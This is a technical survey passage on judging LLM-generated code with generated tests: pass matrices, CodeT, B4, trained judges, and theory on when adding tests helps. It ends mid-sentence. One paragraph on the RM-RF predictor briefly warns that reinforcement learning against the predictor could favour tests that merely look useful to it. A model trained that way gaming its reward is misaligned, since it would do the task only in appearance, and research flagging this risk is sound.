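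A test suite accepts a program only if it passes every test, so adding tests can raise the share of wrong programs rejected (the true negative rate) but can also lower the share of correct programs accepted (the true positive rate). *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports that the tests in the original CodeContests dataset rejected 81.5% of wrong programs. Expanded versions of CodeContests+, with up to five times as many tests, rejected up to 89.4%, but they also rejected more correct programs. *CodeContests-O* instead revised the tests repeatedly, removing bad ones and adding harder ones, which raised the true positive rate from 86.0% to 89.4% and the true negative rate from 89.4% to 90.9%.

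Invalid inputs can distort such comparisons, because a correct program may fail on an input that breaks the problem's rules. *CodeHacker* (2026) therefore adds a third measure, the share of tests with valid inputs, and removes invalid tests before comparing datasets on 2,000 problems. With help from human experts, *AetherCode* (2025) reached 100% on both the true positive and the true negative rate, but only for the programs it had collected. A new wrong program may contain a mistake that none of those had.

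Some researchers instead report *recall*, another name for the true positive rate, and *precision*, the share of accepted programs that are correct. The test-writing method from He and colleagues raised precision by 11.2 percentage points and recall by 11.0 points on average.

Precision depends on the solver as well as the tests. Suppose a suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a solver's programs are correct, 90% of the accepted programs are correct. If only one program in a hundred is correct, the figure drops to about 8%, because the wrong programs that pass outnumber the correct ones. A suite that works well for judging programs on easy tasks can therefore work poorly on hard ones.

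### Predicting the result without running the tests

Measuring a mutation score is slow, because every test may have to run on every mutant. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained a model to predict the results by reading the code. It receives a source file, the existing tests and one new test, and answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Will the tests still compile and run with the new one added?
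- Will the new test increase coverage?
- Will it kill additional mutants?

The researchers assembled 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go and ran them to obtain the true answers. Their best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, had an average F1 score of 0.69 over the three questions on projects it had not seen in training, compared with 0.59 without the special training. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. On a separate set of newer projects with tests written by other models, including GPT-5, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, depending on the question and language.

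The method saves a lot of time. Even a larger model with 22 billion parameters made all its predictions in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

The predictions are more reliable for ranking test writers than for estimating each one's share of useful tests. A test counted as useful if it ran correctly and increased coverage or killed more mutants. The model predicted that 33% of GPT-5's tests would be useful, and when the tests were run, 36% were. The two figures are close because large errors for individual languages cancel out. The model predicted 41% for Go, where the true figure was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. GPT-5 still came first among six test writers, both in the predictions and when the tests were run.

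Not running the tests also loses information. The predictor was especially poor at detecting missing dependencies and duplicated names, which a computer reports as soon as it tries to build the project. Its yes-or-no answers leave out the program's output, which a solver could use to find a mistake. Bruches and colleagues propose using the model as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning but have not tested it in that role. One risk is that training would favor tests the predictor rates as useful over tests that are useful.

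### What each kind of error costs

A test suite can reject a correct program or accept a faulty one. Which error is worse depends on what the tests are for.

When tests choose among candidate programs, rejecting a few correct ones does little harm as long as one remains. But an unsound test seldom rejects only a few. If each input has only one right output, every correct program fails the test, and a rule that requires passing every test leaves no correct program to choose. If the rule instead picks the program that passes the most tests, each correct program loses one point, which matters only if a wrong program gains it. The toxicity rate is therefore worth measuring separately. Accepting wrong programs creates ties between them and correct ones. If five correct and five wrong programs pass every test, a random choice among them is right half the time.

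Wrong rejections are more dangerous for repair than wrong acceptances, because they can lead the solver to break a working program. When the tests wrongly accept a faulty program, repair stops and the fault remains, as it would have without tests. The program is no worse, though the user may trust it more.

In reinforcement learning, a wrongly rejected program earns no reward. If the tests reject every correct attempt at a task, and the wrong attempts fail too, all attempts score the same and the solver learns nothing from them. This wastes computation but doesn't reinforce a mistake, as wrongly accepting a program does. A true negative rate measured before training can therefore overstate how well the tests will catch wrong programs during training. It is measured on wrong programs that people or models had already written, while the solver may shift toward the kinds of mistake that the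 tests miss.

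## Choosing a program by pass counts and agreement

When a solver writes several programs for a task and a test writer writes several tests, running every program on every test produces a *pass matrix*. The matrix has a 1 wherever a program passes a test and a 0 wherever it fails. For a new task, the matrix is often the only evidence for choosing a program.

### One pass matrix

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, illustrate the difficulty with the pattern of zeros and ones below. The table shows one set of programs and tests that produces this pattern when the task is to return the sum of a and b.

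| Program returns | 1 and 2 give 3 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 2 and 2 give 4 | 1 and 3 give 3 | 2 and 3 give 6 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| b + a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| a × b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| b to the power a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The two adding programs are correct. The last two tests are wrong, because their expected outputs are products instead of sums.

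*Pass-count selection* keeps the program that passes the most tests. Here it picks a × b, which is wrong. The two wrong tests are toxic because a × b passes both.

CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group and the tests it passes form a *consensus set*, scored as the number of programs times the number of tests. The adding programs score 2 × 3 = 6, the multiplying program scores 1 × 4 = 4, and the power program scores 1 × 2 = 2. CodeT therefore returns one of the correct programs.

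### How CodeT works

The method has four steps:

1. The solver receives the name and description of a function and writes 100 programs. The researchers deleted any worked examples from the description, because the model could have copied them as tests.
2. The same model receives the same text, followed by an empty function body, a comment asking it to check the function, and the word `assert`, which begins a Python test. The model continues the text by writing tests. It does this 100 times, and CodeT keeps up to five valid tests from each attempt.
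3. The computer runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass the same ones.
4. CodeT scores the groups and returns any program from the best one.

The idea comes from RANSAC, short for "random sample consensus", a 1981 method for fitting a model to data that contains many bad measurements. RANSAC repeatedly guesses a model from a few random data points, counts how many other points fit it, and keeps the guess with the most support. In CodeT, a guess is a random program together with a test that it passes. Its support consists of every pairing of a program from the same group with a test that the group passes, which is why the score is a product. With only a few hundred programs, CodeT can check every group instead of sampling.

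CodeT assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are wrong in different ways, so they rarely form large groups. A model that misreads a task the same way every time breaks both assumptions. If the solver had written a × b twice, the multiplying group would have scored 2 × 4 = 8 and CodeT would have returned a wrong program.

In practice, CodeT multiplies the number of tests a group of programs passes by the square root of the number of programs in the group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues wanted passing more tests to matter more than having more programs. Under the plain product, five programs that pass one test tie with one program that passes five. With the square root, the single program scores 5 and the group of five scores about 2.2.

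Taking the square root of the group size can change which group wins. One HumanEval task asks for a program that removes the vowels from a text. The solver wrote 31 correct programs, which each passed 170 tests, and 41 programs that did not remove capital vowels, which each passed 147. The plain product ranks the wrong group first, by 6,027 to 5,270, while the square root ranks the correct group first, by about 946 to 941. In the sum example, the adding programs still win with the square root, but only by 4.24 to 4.

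### What CodeT gained

The table shows the share of HumanEval tasks that three versions of Codex solved with different methods Chen, Zhang and colleagues used to choose a program. Counting only the tests is pass-count selection.

| Model | One attempt | Counting only tests | Counting only programs | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 29.9% | 41.2% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 44.4% | 50.2% |
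| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% | 65.8% |

Pass-count selection did worse than a single attempt for the two weaker models, but it added more than 11 percentage points for the strongest, which also wrote the best tests. CodeT did better than either count alone for all three models.

One task, checking whether every number in a list is below a threshold, shows why both counts are needed. The largest group had 61 correct programs, which passed 218 tests. A second group had 30 programs that mishandled numbers equal to the threshold, and these passed 226 tests. At least eight of those tests must be wrong, because the correct programs fail them. Choosing by pass count alone would have picked the second group, but CodeT picked the first because that group had about twice as many programs.

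The gains were smaller on harder tasks. On APPS, a collection of programming problems at three levels, CodeT raised the share that code-davinci-002 solved from 27.2% to 34.6% at the introductory level, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% at the competition level. On CodeContests the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The model had written 1,000 programs for each CodeContests problem, and at least one was correct for 13.9% of the problems, so CodeT failed to choose a correct program for most of the problems that had one.

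Weaker models solved more tasks when they used better tests. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters, solved 36.7% of HumanEval tasks when it chose among its programs with its own tests, and 47.7% with tests from code-davinci-002. The stronger code-cushman-001 gained less from these tests, rising from 44.5% to 47.1%. Ten tests per task were enough to give code-davinci-002 a gain of 9.5 points.

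Codex's programs for the same task varied widely. The 100 programs that code-cushman-001 wrote for each HumanEval task fell into 26.8 groups on average, and the top-ranked group held about ten of them.

### Comparing outputs without expected values

The wrong tests in the sum example have valid inputs but incorrect expected outputs. Some methods therefore ignore the expected outputs and compare what the programs return for the test inputs.

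| Program returns | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Matches with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| b + a | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| a × b | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| b to the power a | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, uses a separate model trained to write inputs. It groups programs that return the same outputs on all of these inputs and takes a program from the largest group, which here is the pair of adding programs.

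MBR-Exec, another method from 2022, is named after *minimum Bayes risk*, the principle of choosing the answer with the lowest expected disagreement. Its "soft" version counts how often each program's output matches another program's on the same input, as in the last column. Its "hard" version gives credit only when two programs match on every input, which amounts to choosing the largest group. In the example, the adding programs win the soft count by only 8 to 7, because the two wrong programs match on three inputs.

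Dropping the expected outputs removes one source of error but also discards useful information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaCode's grouping with the inputs from their own tests. With code-davinci-002, this method solved 55.1% of HumanEval tasks, compared with 65.8% for CodeT. Weak solvers often write trivial programs that return nothing, or 0, whatever the input. These programs behave alike, so they form a large group, but they pass few tests.

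Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on tasks where some of the solver's programs were correct and some were wrong. The table shows how often each rule chose a correct program. The last column gives the range for three settings of their own rule, B4.

| Solver and tasks | Random choice | Largest group | Pass count | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, HumanEval | 39.2% | 55.0% | 57.8% | 71.7% | 70.6–73.1% |
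| CodeGen, HumanEval | 32.5% | 44.8% | 28.6% | 51.5% | 56.8–58.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 65.3% | 80.4% | 58.2% | 79.2% | 78.5–80.5% |
| Codex, hardest APPS level | 7.9% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 17.3% | 23.1–25.2% |

On the hardest tasks, choosing the largest group was worse than choosing at random, because correct programs are rare and the largest group is usually wrong. When most programs were correct, as with DeepSeek-Coder, choosing the largest group did about as well as CodeT.

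For each consensus set, B4 calculates how probable the rest of the pass matrix would be if that set were the correct one. It assumes that wrong programs seldom pass wrong tests and, like CodeT, favors large sets. In the sum example, it scores the adding programs about ten times as high as the multiplying program. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, B4 chose a correct program 6% to 8% more often than CodeT in relative terms.

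Researchers are still developing ways to compare outputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) uses a soft count like the one above, because requiring identical behavior can leave no majority when correct programs differ on a single unusual input. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) describes a method that creates inputs by *fuzzing*, which means changing them automatically to reach new parts of the code. Once the programs exist, the method needs no more calls to a language model. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first checks programs against the examples in the task description, because a model can write many wrong programs that share one mistake. In the sum example, one more multiplying program would reverse the result, giving a × b 12 matches and the adding programs 10.

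### Trained judges and inputs that separate programs

A trained model can also judge the programs. LEVER, a 2023 method, trains a model to estimate whether a program is correct from the task description, the program's text and the result of running it. It combines this estimate with the probability the solver assigned to the program, then adds up the scores of programs that returned the same result. Unlike a pass count, a trained judge can count an implausible result, such as a negative age, against a program even when no test covers it. But it needs training examples labeled as correct or wrong.

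Other judges rank programs without running them. This avoids the risk of executing unsafe code, but can miss errors that a run would reveal at once. *Sifting through the Chaff* (Sun, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which CodeRanker, a judge trained only on right-or-wrong labels, ranked first a program that crashes because it reads past the end of a list. The paper's own judge, RankEF, learns during training to predict the error message as well as the label. On APPS, it chose a correct program 31% more often than CodeRanker, in relative terms.

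Two programs sometimes return the same outputs on all the existing inputs. For example, a + b and a × b agree on the inputs 0 and 0 and on 2 and 2. S* (2025) describes a system in which the solver first debugs its programs over several rounds. A model then writes new inputs for each pair of programs, trying to make them behave differently. For a + b and a × b, the inputs 2 and 3 would work, because the programs return 5 and 6. Finally, a model sees these outputs and picks the better program.

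This focuses on cases that affect the choice, whereas most tests in an ordinary suite give every plausible program the same result. The amount of work grows quickly with the number of programs, since 16 programs make 120 pairs. The model must still decide whether 5 or 6 is right, so misreading the task can lead to the wrong choice here too.

### More tests from a small trained model

If single tests are unreliable, a user can ask for many more of them. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps pass-count selection. For each task in HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with many more ground-truth tests, a solver wrote 200 programs and a test writer wrote 100 tests. Each test was a small suite, and a program earned one point only if it passed every check in the suite.

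More tests led to better choices for every pairing of solver and test writer, and weak solvers gained most. With GPT-4o writing the tests, going from few tests to 100 added about 11 percentage points for Llama3-8B and about 5 for Llama3-70B. Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama3.1-70B when each wrote a single test, but about as good when each wrote 100. More programs did not always help, and in one pairing the results got worse as programs were added.

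The researchers then sorted the tasks into five equal groups by how often the solver succeeded, leaving out those it never solved. Extra tests helped most on the hardest tasks. On easy tasks, most programs are correct, so almost any choice will do.

Because generating 100 tests per task takes a lot of compute, Ma and colleagues trained a small test writer, CodeRM-8B. They had a larger model, Llama3.1-70B, write tests for existing programming tasks, and ran the tests on reference solutions. When a test's expected output was wrong, the larger model corrected it using the result of the run. The researchers discarded tests that accepted wrong programs from a weaker model and trained Llama3.1-8B on the rest. Without this filtering, the trained model's result on MBPP+ was 65.0% instead of 66.3%.

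The table compares selection rules with 100 programs per task. The test writer for MBR-Exec and CodeT was Llama3.1-70B.

| Selection rule | Llama3-8B, HumanEval Plus | GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval Plus | Llama3-8B, LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.6% | 83.0% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| MBR-Exec | 60.3% | 85.2% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 85.3% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
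| Pass count with CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 86.4% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

CodeT added 11.7 points for Llama3-8B on HumanEval Plus but only 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. Pass-count selection did better on both, whereas CodeT did better in the Codex experiments. Which model wrote the tests explains only part of the difference, because pass-count selection also reached 72.0% on HumanEval Plus with tests from Llama3.1-70B, the model that wrote CodeT's tests.

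The two methods also differed in more than their selection rules. The pass-count method grouped its checks into suites, while CodeT used single checks. The pass-count method's test writer was also given one of the candidate programs and may have copied its mistakes. The table therefore does not establish that counting passes is a better rule than CodeT's.

Tests from the small model CodeRM-8B were less accurate individually than tests from the much larger Llama3.1-70B, but more accurate in combination. A single test classified programs correctly 69.6% of the time for CodeRM-8B and 73.7% for Llama3.1-70B. With 100 tests, CodeRM-8B reached 80.5% and Llama3.1-70B reached 78.3%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the small model's tests were more varied, so that their errors overlapped less.

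They also tried giving harder tasks more tests. A small classifier estimated each task's difficulty from the solver's internal state, and a formula divided up the budget. If λ is the estimated chance that one program is correct, the formula values b units of computation at

1 − (1 − λ)ᵇ,

which is the chance that at least one of b programs is correct. The gain was small, at most about half a percentage point on MBPP+. The formula was designed for deciding how many programs to write, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit decisions about tests.

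### Comparisons on stronger models

With recent models, the choice among these rules can matter very little. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared three rules that use only outputs: the largest group, the soft version of MBR-Exec, and a vote weighted by how often each program runs without an error. The paper tested three models from the Gemini 3 generation at three reasoning levels on HumanEval+ (also written HumanEval Plus) and MBPP+, with 50 programs and 50 inputs per task. None of the 18 combinations of model, reasoning level and benchmark showed a statistically significant difference between the largest group and either of the other rules.

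The source of the inputs mattered more. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on HumanEval+ when the rule was to choose the largest group.

| Source of the inputs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples of each | 97.2% |
| Model writes inputs directly | 95.8% |
| Random values | 89.4% |
| Examples in the task description | 86.6% |

Jiang and colleagues also tried a vote that was too strict, discarding any program that crashed on even one input. It solved only 44% to 77% of HumanEval+ tasks, while taking the first valid program solved at least 90.9%. Model-written inputs sometimes fall outside the range the task allows, and a correct program may crash on them.

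The three main rules tied partly because there was little left to gain. The programs for one task formed only 1.2 to 1.5 groups on average, and the largest group held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs. The rules missed an available correct program on about 1.5% to 2.7% of tasks. On MBPP+, choosing among programs sometimes gained nothing. With Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning, the three rules solved 91.8% to 92.3% of tasks, while the first valid program solved 92.6%. One attempt without random sampling solved 95.2%, but this comparison is rough because the researchers reused that attempt for every reasoning level. Random sampling makes the programs more varied but can make each one worse.

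The selection rules still perform differently on harder tasks. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) had three large open models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1) each write ten programs and ten test suites per task, on benchmarks covering software libraries, quantum programming and puzzles. Pass-count selection beat MBR-Exec on all three benchmarks with all three models. MBR-Exec may have been at a disadvantage because it received only passes and failures, not the programs' actual outputs.

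On the quantum tasks, GPT-OSS-120B solved 42.0% with a random choice and 47.7% with the hard version of MBR-Exec. With pass-count selection, the model solved 48.5% when a program earned a point only for passing a whole suite, and 54.1% when a program earned credit for each test it passed. CodeT also improved with partial credit, from 51.3% to 54.1%. On the software-library tasks, the same model solved 37.2% with a random choice and only 38.2% with the better version of CodeT.

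Menet and colleagues explain the advantage of partial credit with a calculation. Suppose that two programs agree on a share μ of all possible tests, and a researcher estimates their similarity from m random ones. The soft estimate is the share of the m tests on which they agree. The hard estimate is 1 if they agree on all m and 0 otherwise. For a single-test suite, the two signal-to-noise ratios (the squared average of an estimate divided by its variance) are

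soft: mμ / (1 − μ)

hard: μᵐ / (1 − μᵐ).

With μ = 0.5 and m = 10, the soft ratio is 10 and the hard ratio is about 0.001. The hard estimate is 0 in all but one of 1,024 cases, so it almost never detects any similarity between the programs. The calculation is about how precisely a few tests measure similarity, and similar programs can still all be wrong. In the experiments, the hard estimates produced rankings slightly closer to the programs' true correctness than the soft estimates did, but they were much noisier.

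### Declining to answer

All of these rules return a program even when the evidence is poor. In the sum example, the winning group contains only half of the programs and passes three of the five tests. A more cautious system could refuse to answer when support falls below some minimum. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that group size would help decide when to refuse. On tasks where their method missed an available correct program, the largest group held 25.6 of the 50 programs on average, compared with the usual 38 to 48.

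*Selective generation* sets the minimum from data, because a guessed minimum gives no assurance about how many of the remaining answers are wrong. Jeong and colleagues give each program a confidence score. Their system returns the program if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise answers "I don't know". The threshold is meant to control the *false discovery rate*, the share of returned programs that are wrong. By default, the confidence score is the average log-probability that the solver gave to the program's tokens.

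To set the threshold, the researchers use tasks that have reference solutions. They generate hundreds of inputs per task by fuzzing, run the reference solution to get the expected outputs, and use these tests to label the solver's programs as right or wrong. They then choose the lowest threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the false discovery rate under the target, because a lower threshold lets the system answer more often. In their main experiments, the target was 30% and the guarantee held with a probability of at least 90%. If no threshold meets the target, the method reports the lowest bound it can achieve.

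On APPS, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong when the system answered every task. With the threshold, 22.4% of the returned programs were wrong, but the system answered only 33.7% of tasks. Returning the highest-scoring half gave an error rate of 29.1%, with no guarantee. These figures use a lenient definition of "correct", under which a program needs to pass only about 65% of the tests that could be generated for the task.

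The same filter can follow another selection method. Jeong and colleagues applied it to programs that CodeT had chosen from GPT-3.5 Turbo's output, with a target of 25% and a required pass rate of 70%. On MBPP, the error rate fell from 49.8% to 14.8%, and the system answered 58.7% of tasks. On HumanEval, the error rate fell from 31.2% to 13.5%, and the system answered 80.8% of tasks.

In the CodeT experiment, half of the confidence score came from extra tests that took their expected outputs from the reference solution. A user with a new task has no reference solution, so could not compute the score. The guarantee also assumes that new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold, so a threshold set on short Python exercises offers no assurance for changes to a large software project.

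## When more tests help and when they mislead

Adding tests makes pass-count selection more reliable when a correct program tends to pass more tests than a wrong one, but more likely to pick the wrong one when the wrong program tends to pass more.

### The average lead per test

A simple model assumes that a correct program passes every sound test and fails every unsound one. Three probabilities describe everything else:

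- q is the share of generated tests that are sound.
- a is the chance that a wrong program passes a sound test.
- b is the chance that a wrong program passes an unsound test.

Suppose that one correct and one wrong program both run on a new test. With probability q the test is sound, so the correct program passes it. The wrong one fails with probability 1 − a, and in that case the correct program gains a point on it. With probability 1 − q the test is unsound, so the correct program fails. The wrong one passes with probability b and gains a point. In every other case the two programs get the same result. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

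μ = q(1 − a) − (1 − q)b.

The formula matches the scores in the earlier example, where four programs were meant to return the sum of two numbers. Three of the five tests are sound, so q = 0.6. The multiplying program passes two of the three sound tests and both unsound ones, so a = 2/3, b = 1 and μ = −0.2. Over five tests, this gives the adding programs a deficit of one point, and they do lose to the multiplying program by 3 to 4. The power program has a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and μ = 0.2, and it loses to the adding programs by one point.

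The two wrong programs have different values of a and b, so a single pair of values for a whole task is an average. A positive average lead does not protect against a wrong program that passes unusually many unsound tests.

### Letting the number of tests grow

Wang and colleagues proved a theorem about this lead in the paper that introduced their training method, CURE. As the number of tests m grows, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive. If μ is negative, the chance approaches 0. If μ is zero, it approaches one half, unless the tests never separate the two programs.

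The proof treats the tests as independent. Each test changes the lead by +1, 0 or −1, so after m tests the lead is about μm, while its random variation grows only with the square root of m. For positive μ, the chance that the correct program ties or loses is at most

exp(−μ²m / 8).

Because μ is squared, a lead half as large needs four times as many tests for the same assurance.

Chen, Hong and colleagues ran simulations with q = 0.3, a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, values they based on measurements of the model CodeGen on HumanEval. These give μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11. The table shows the chance that one correct program beats one wrong program for b = 0.1 and other values of b. The calculation uses a normal approximation and counts ties as losses.

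| b | μ | 30 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.257 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the first row, 70% of the tests are unsound, yet adding more tests still helps. An unsound test makes the correct program lose a point to the wrong one only if the wrong program makes the same mistake as the test, which happens one time in ten. When it happens three times in ten, the same number of sound tests no longer makes up for the lost points, and generating more tests makes the results worse.

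The theorem's bound is much weaker than these figures. For μ = 0.11 and 100 tests, it guarantees only that the correct program wins at least 14% of the time. Guaranteeing 95% takes almost 2,000 tests, while the normal approximation reaches 95% at about 62. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the sign of μ determines whether the correct program wins as tests are added, and that fewer tests are needed to settle this when μ is further from zero.

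### How many tests must be sound

Setting μ to zero gives the break-even share of sound tests:

q = b / (1 − a + b).

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write tests, using two different rewards, one of them built on μ, and then measured a and b. The table gives the break-even share for their values and some others.

| Source of the values | a | b | Break-even share of sound tests |
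|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Chen, Hong and colleagues | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Simple reward | 42.2% | 14.7% | 20% |
| Reward built on μ | 36.5% | 9.1% | 13% |
| Simulation, with wrong programs passing more unsound tests | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| Simulation, with wrong programs passing every unsound test | 40% | 100% | 62.5% |

This helps explain how Wang and colleagues could improve results on LiveBench when only 27.8% of the tests were correct. On Codeforces tasks, they found that only 7.2% of the tests from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct were correct, yet using 16 tests to choose among 16 programs raised the share of solved tasks from 6.7% to 9.1%. The 7.2% average probably understates q on the tasks where selection can succeed. Those are the tasks for which the solver wrote a correct program, and a model that can solve a task is more likely to write correct tests for it.

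The last row of the table corresponds to a cautious assumption that other researchers have built into their guarantees. Xu and colleagues call their method Test Cases Scaling. It writes tests for each of N candidate programs, pools all K tests and keeps the program that passes the most. Their analysis uses two quantities:

- α is the chance that the reference solution fails a random test from the pool, which is 1 − q.
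- δ is the chance that a random test is sound and a wrong program fails it, taken for the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If all wrong programs are alike, δ is q(1 − a).

If the tests are independent, at least one candidate is correct and δ is greater than α, the chance of selecting a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2).

The factor N − 1 accounts for every wrong program that might win. For example, with 16 candidates, q = 0.9 and a = 0.4, the margin δ − α is 0.54 − 0.1 = 0.44. The bound is then above 1 with 16 tests, which is uninformative, but about 3% with 64 tests.

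The condition δ > α counts every unsound test as a point for the wrong program, which is equivalent to setting b to 1 in the model, so that μ = δ − α. The condition is therefore sufficient for reliable selection but not necessary. In the simulation by Chen, Hong and colleagues, δ is 0.18 and α is 0.7, which is far from meeting the condition, yet μ is positive and more tests help. Xu and colleagues present δ > α as protection against the worst case. That caution is partly justified in their method, because the test writer sees a candidate program before writing a test and may copy the candidate's mistake into a test that the candidate then passes.

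The experiments varied the number of tests per program and used the same trained model to write both the tests and the programs. The model wrote 16 programs per task on TACO, a collection of competition problems, and 32 on LiveCodeBench.

| Model size and benchmark | One attempt | 1 test per program | 2 tests per program | 4 tests per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TACO | 12.3% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 22.1% |
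| 7 billion parameters, TACO | 24.1% | 35.4% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench | 20.6% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, LiveCodeBench | 37.0% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 50.5% |

More tests helped every time, but most of the gain came from the first test per program. Some tasks had no correct program to find, so extra tests could not help. On others, the extra tests may have repeated the earlier tests' errors.

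Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, make the same cautious assumption about unsound tests. They write p for the chance that a test is valid and c for the share of the program's branches that the tests cover, and assume that a valid test catches a wrong program with probability c. The margin becomes p(1 + c) − 1, so tests help only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). They estimate that, with 96% coverage, raising GPT-4o-mini's result on HumanEval+ from 82.6% to 87.1% by choosing among 100 programs takes 71 test suites if p is 0.70, 30 if it is 0.80 and 21 if it is 0.85.

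These estimates depend heavily on treating coverage as the chance of catching an error. Experiments on generated suites have shown that a test can run a faulty branch without exposing the fault. If a valid suite caught a wrong program only 40% of the time, the number of suites needed at p = 0.80 would rise from 30 to about 680 under the same formula.

### Adding programs instead of tests

Wang and colleagues' theorem compares one correct program with one wrong one. A solver usually writes many wrong programs, and each could score well by luck. Chen, Hong and colleagues proved that if the number of wrong programs grows while the tests stay fixed, the chance that a correct program outscores all the wrong ones falls to zero.

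Suppose nine of 30 tests are sound, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. Every correct program passes exactly nine tests, and each wrong program has about an 8.6% chance of passing nine or more. If a fifth of the solver's programs are correct, a batch of ten contains eight wrong programs, and the chance that all eight pass fewer than nine tests is about 49%. In a batch of 50, which contains 40 wrong programs, that chance falls to about 3%. Writing more programs raises the chance that at least one is correct, but unless the number of tests also grows, it lowers the chance that pass counts will identify a correct one.

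Under a companion theorem, pass-count selection approaches perfect accuracy as the number of sound tests grows, as long as wrong programs do not pass every sound test. The theorem needs no condition on b because it keeps the number of unsound tests fixed. In practice, a test writer produces both kinds together, so the sign of μ matters again.

CodeT behaves differently as programs multiply, because it also counts how many programs agree. With a large number of programs, each consensus set's share of them settles down to a fixed value. Chen, Hong and colleagues proved that the correct set then wins if

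(share of correct programs) × (number of sound tests) > (share in the wrong set) × (number of tests it passes)

for a given wrong set. If the inequality points the other way, the wrong set wins with a probability that approaches 1. In the sum example, the adding programs pass three tests and the multiplying program passes four. If 10% of a solver's programs add and 7% multiply, the comparison is 0.30 to 0.28, and CodeT picks the adding programs more and more reliably as the solver writes more. If 8% multiply, it is 0.30 to 0.32, and CodeT becomes more and more certain of the wrong answer, even though there are fewer multiplying programs than adding ones.

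CodeT thus needs correct programs to be common enough, while pass-count selection needs enough sound tests. In the simulations, averaged over 20,000 random trials per setting, adding programs improved CodeT but worsened pass-count selection, which improved with more tests.

### The most probable explanation of the results

Chen, Hong and colleagues also worked out the best possible rule. It picks the most probable verdict given the pass matrix, where a verdict labels every program correct or wrong and every test sound or unsound. By Bayes' theorem, a verdict's probability given the matrix is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the matrix if the verdict were true.

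Four programs and five tests allow 2⁹ = 512 verdicts, but almost all of them are impossible under the model. Correct programs must pass exactly the sound tests, so they all belong to a single consensus set. The matrix does not distinguish programs within a set, so only one verdict per set remains, which makes three in the sum example.

The calculation still needs q, a, b and the share of programs that are correct, and nobody knows these for a new task. B4, the team's practical rule, averages over all possible values of each, giving more weight to values that seem likely beforehand. It expresses these prior beliefs as Beta distributions, a standard family of curves for a quantity between 0 and 1. Each average then reduces to a Beta function,

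B(x, y) = ∫₀¹ tˣ⁻¹(1 − t)ʸ⁻¹ dt,

and the four unknowns give the four Beta functions of the method's name. For a consensus set of g programs that pass k tests, out of N programs and m tests in all, the score is

B(n₁ + 1, E₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, E₀ − n₀ + β) × B(g + γ, N − g + 1) × B(k + γ, m − k + 1).

If the set is the correct one, all other programs are wrong. E₁ is the number of results these wrong programs have on sound tests, and n₁ is how many of those are passes. E₀ and n₀ are the same counts for unsound tests. The four factors concern a, b, the share of correct programs, and q, in that order.

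The settings β and γ are both greater than 1. Choosing a large β reflects a belief that b is close to zero, and a large γ favors large sets, as CodeT does. Chen, Hong and colleagues justified the belief about b by measuring b for each HumanEval task with five models. Most values of b were near zero, while the values of a were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1.

With β and γ both set to 10, the sum example gives these scores:

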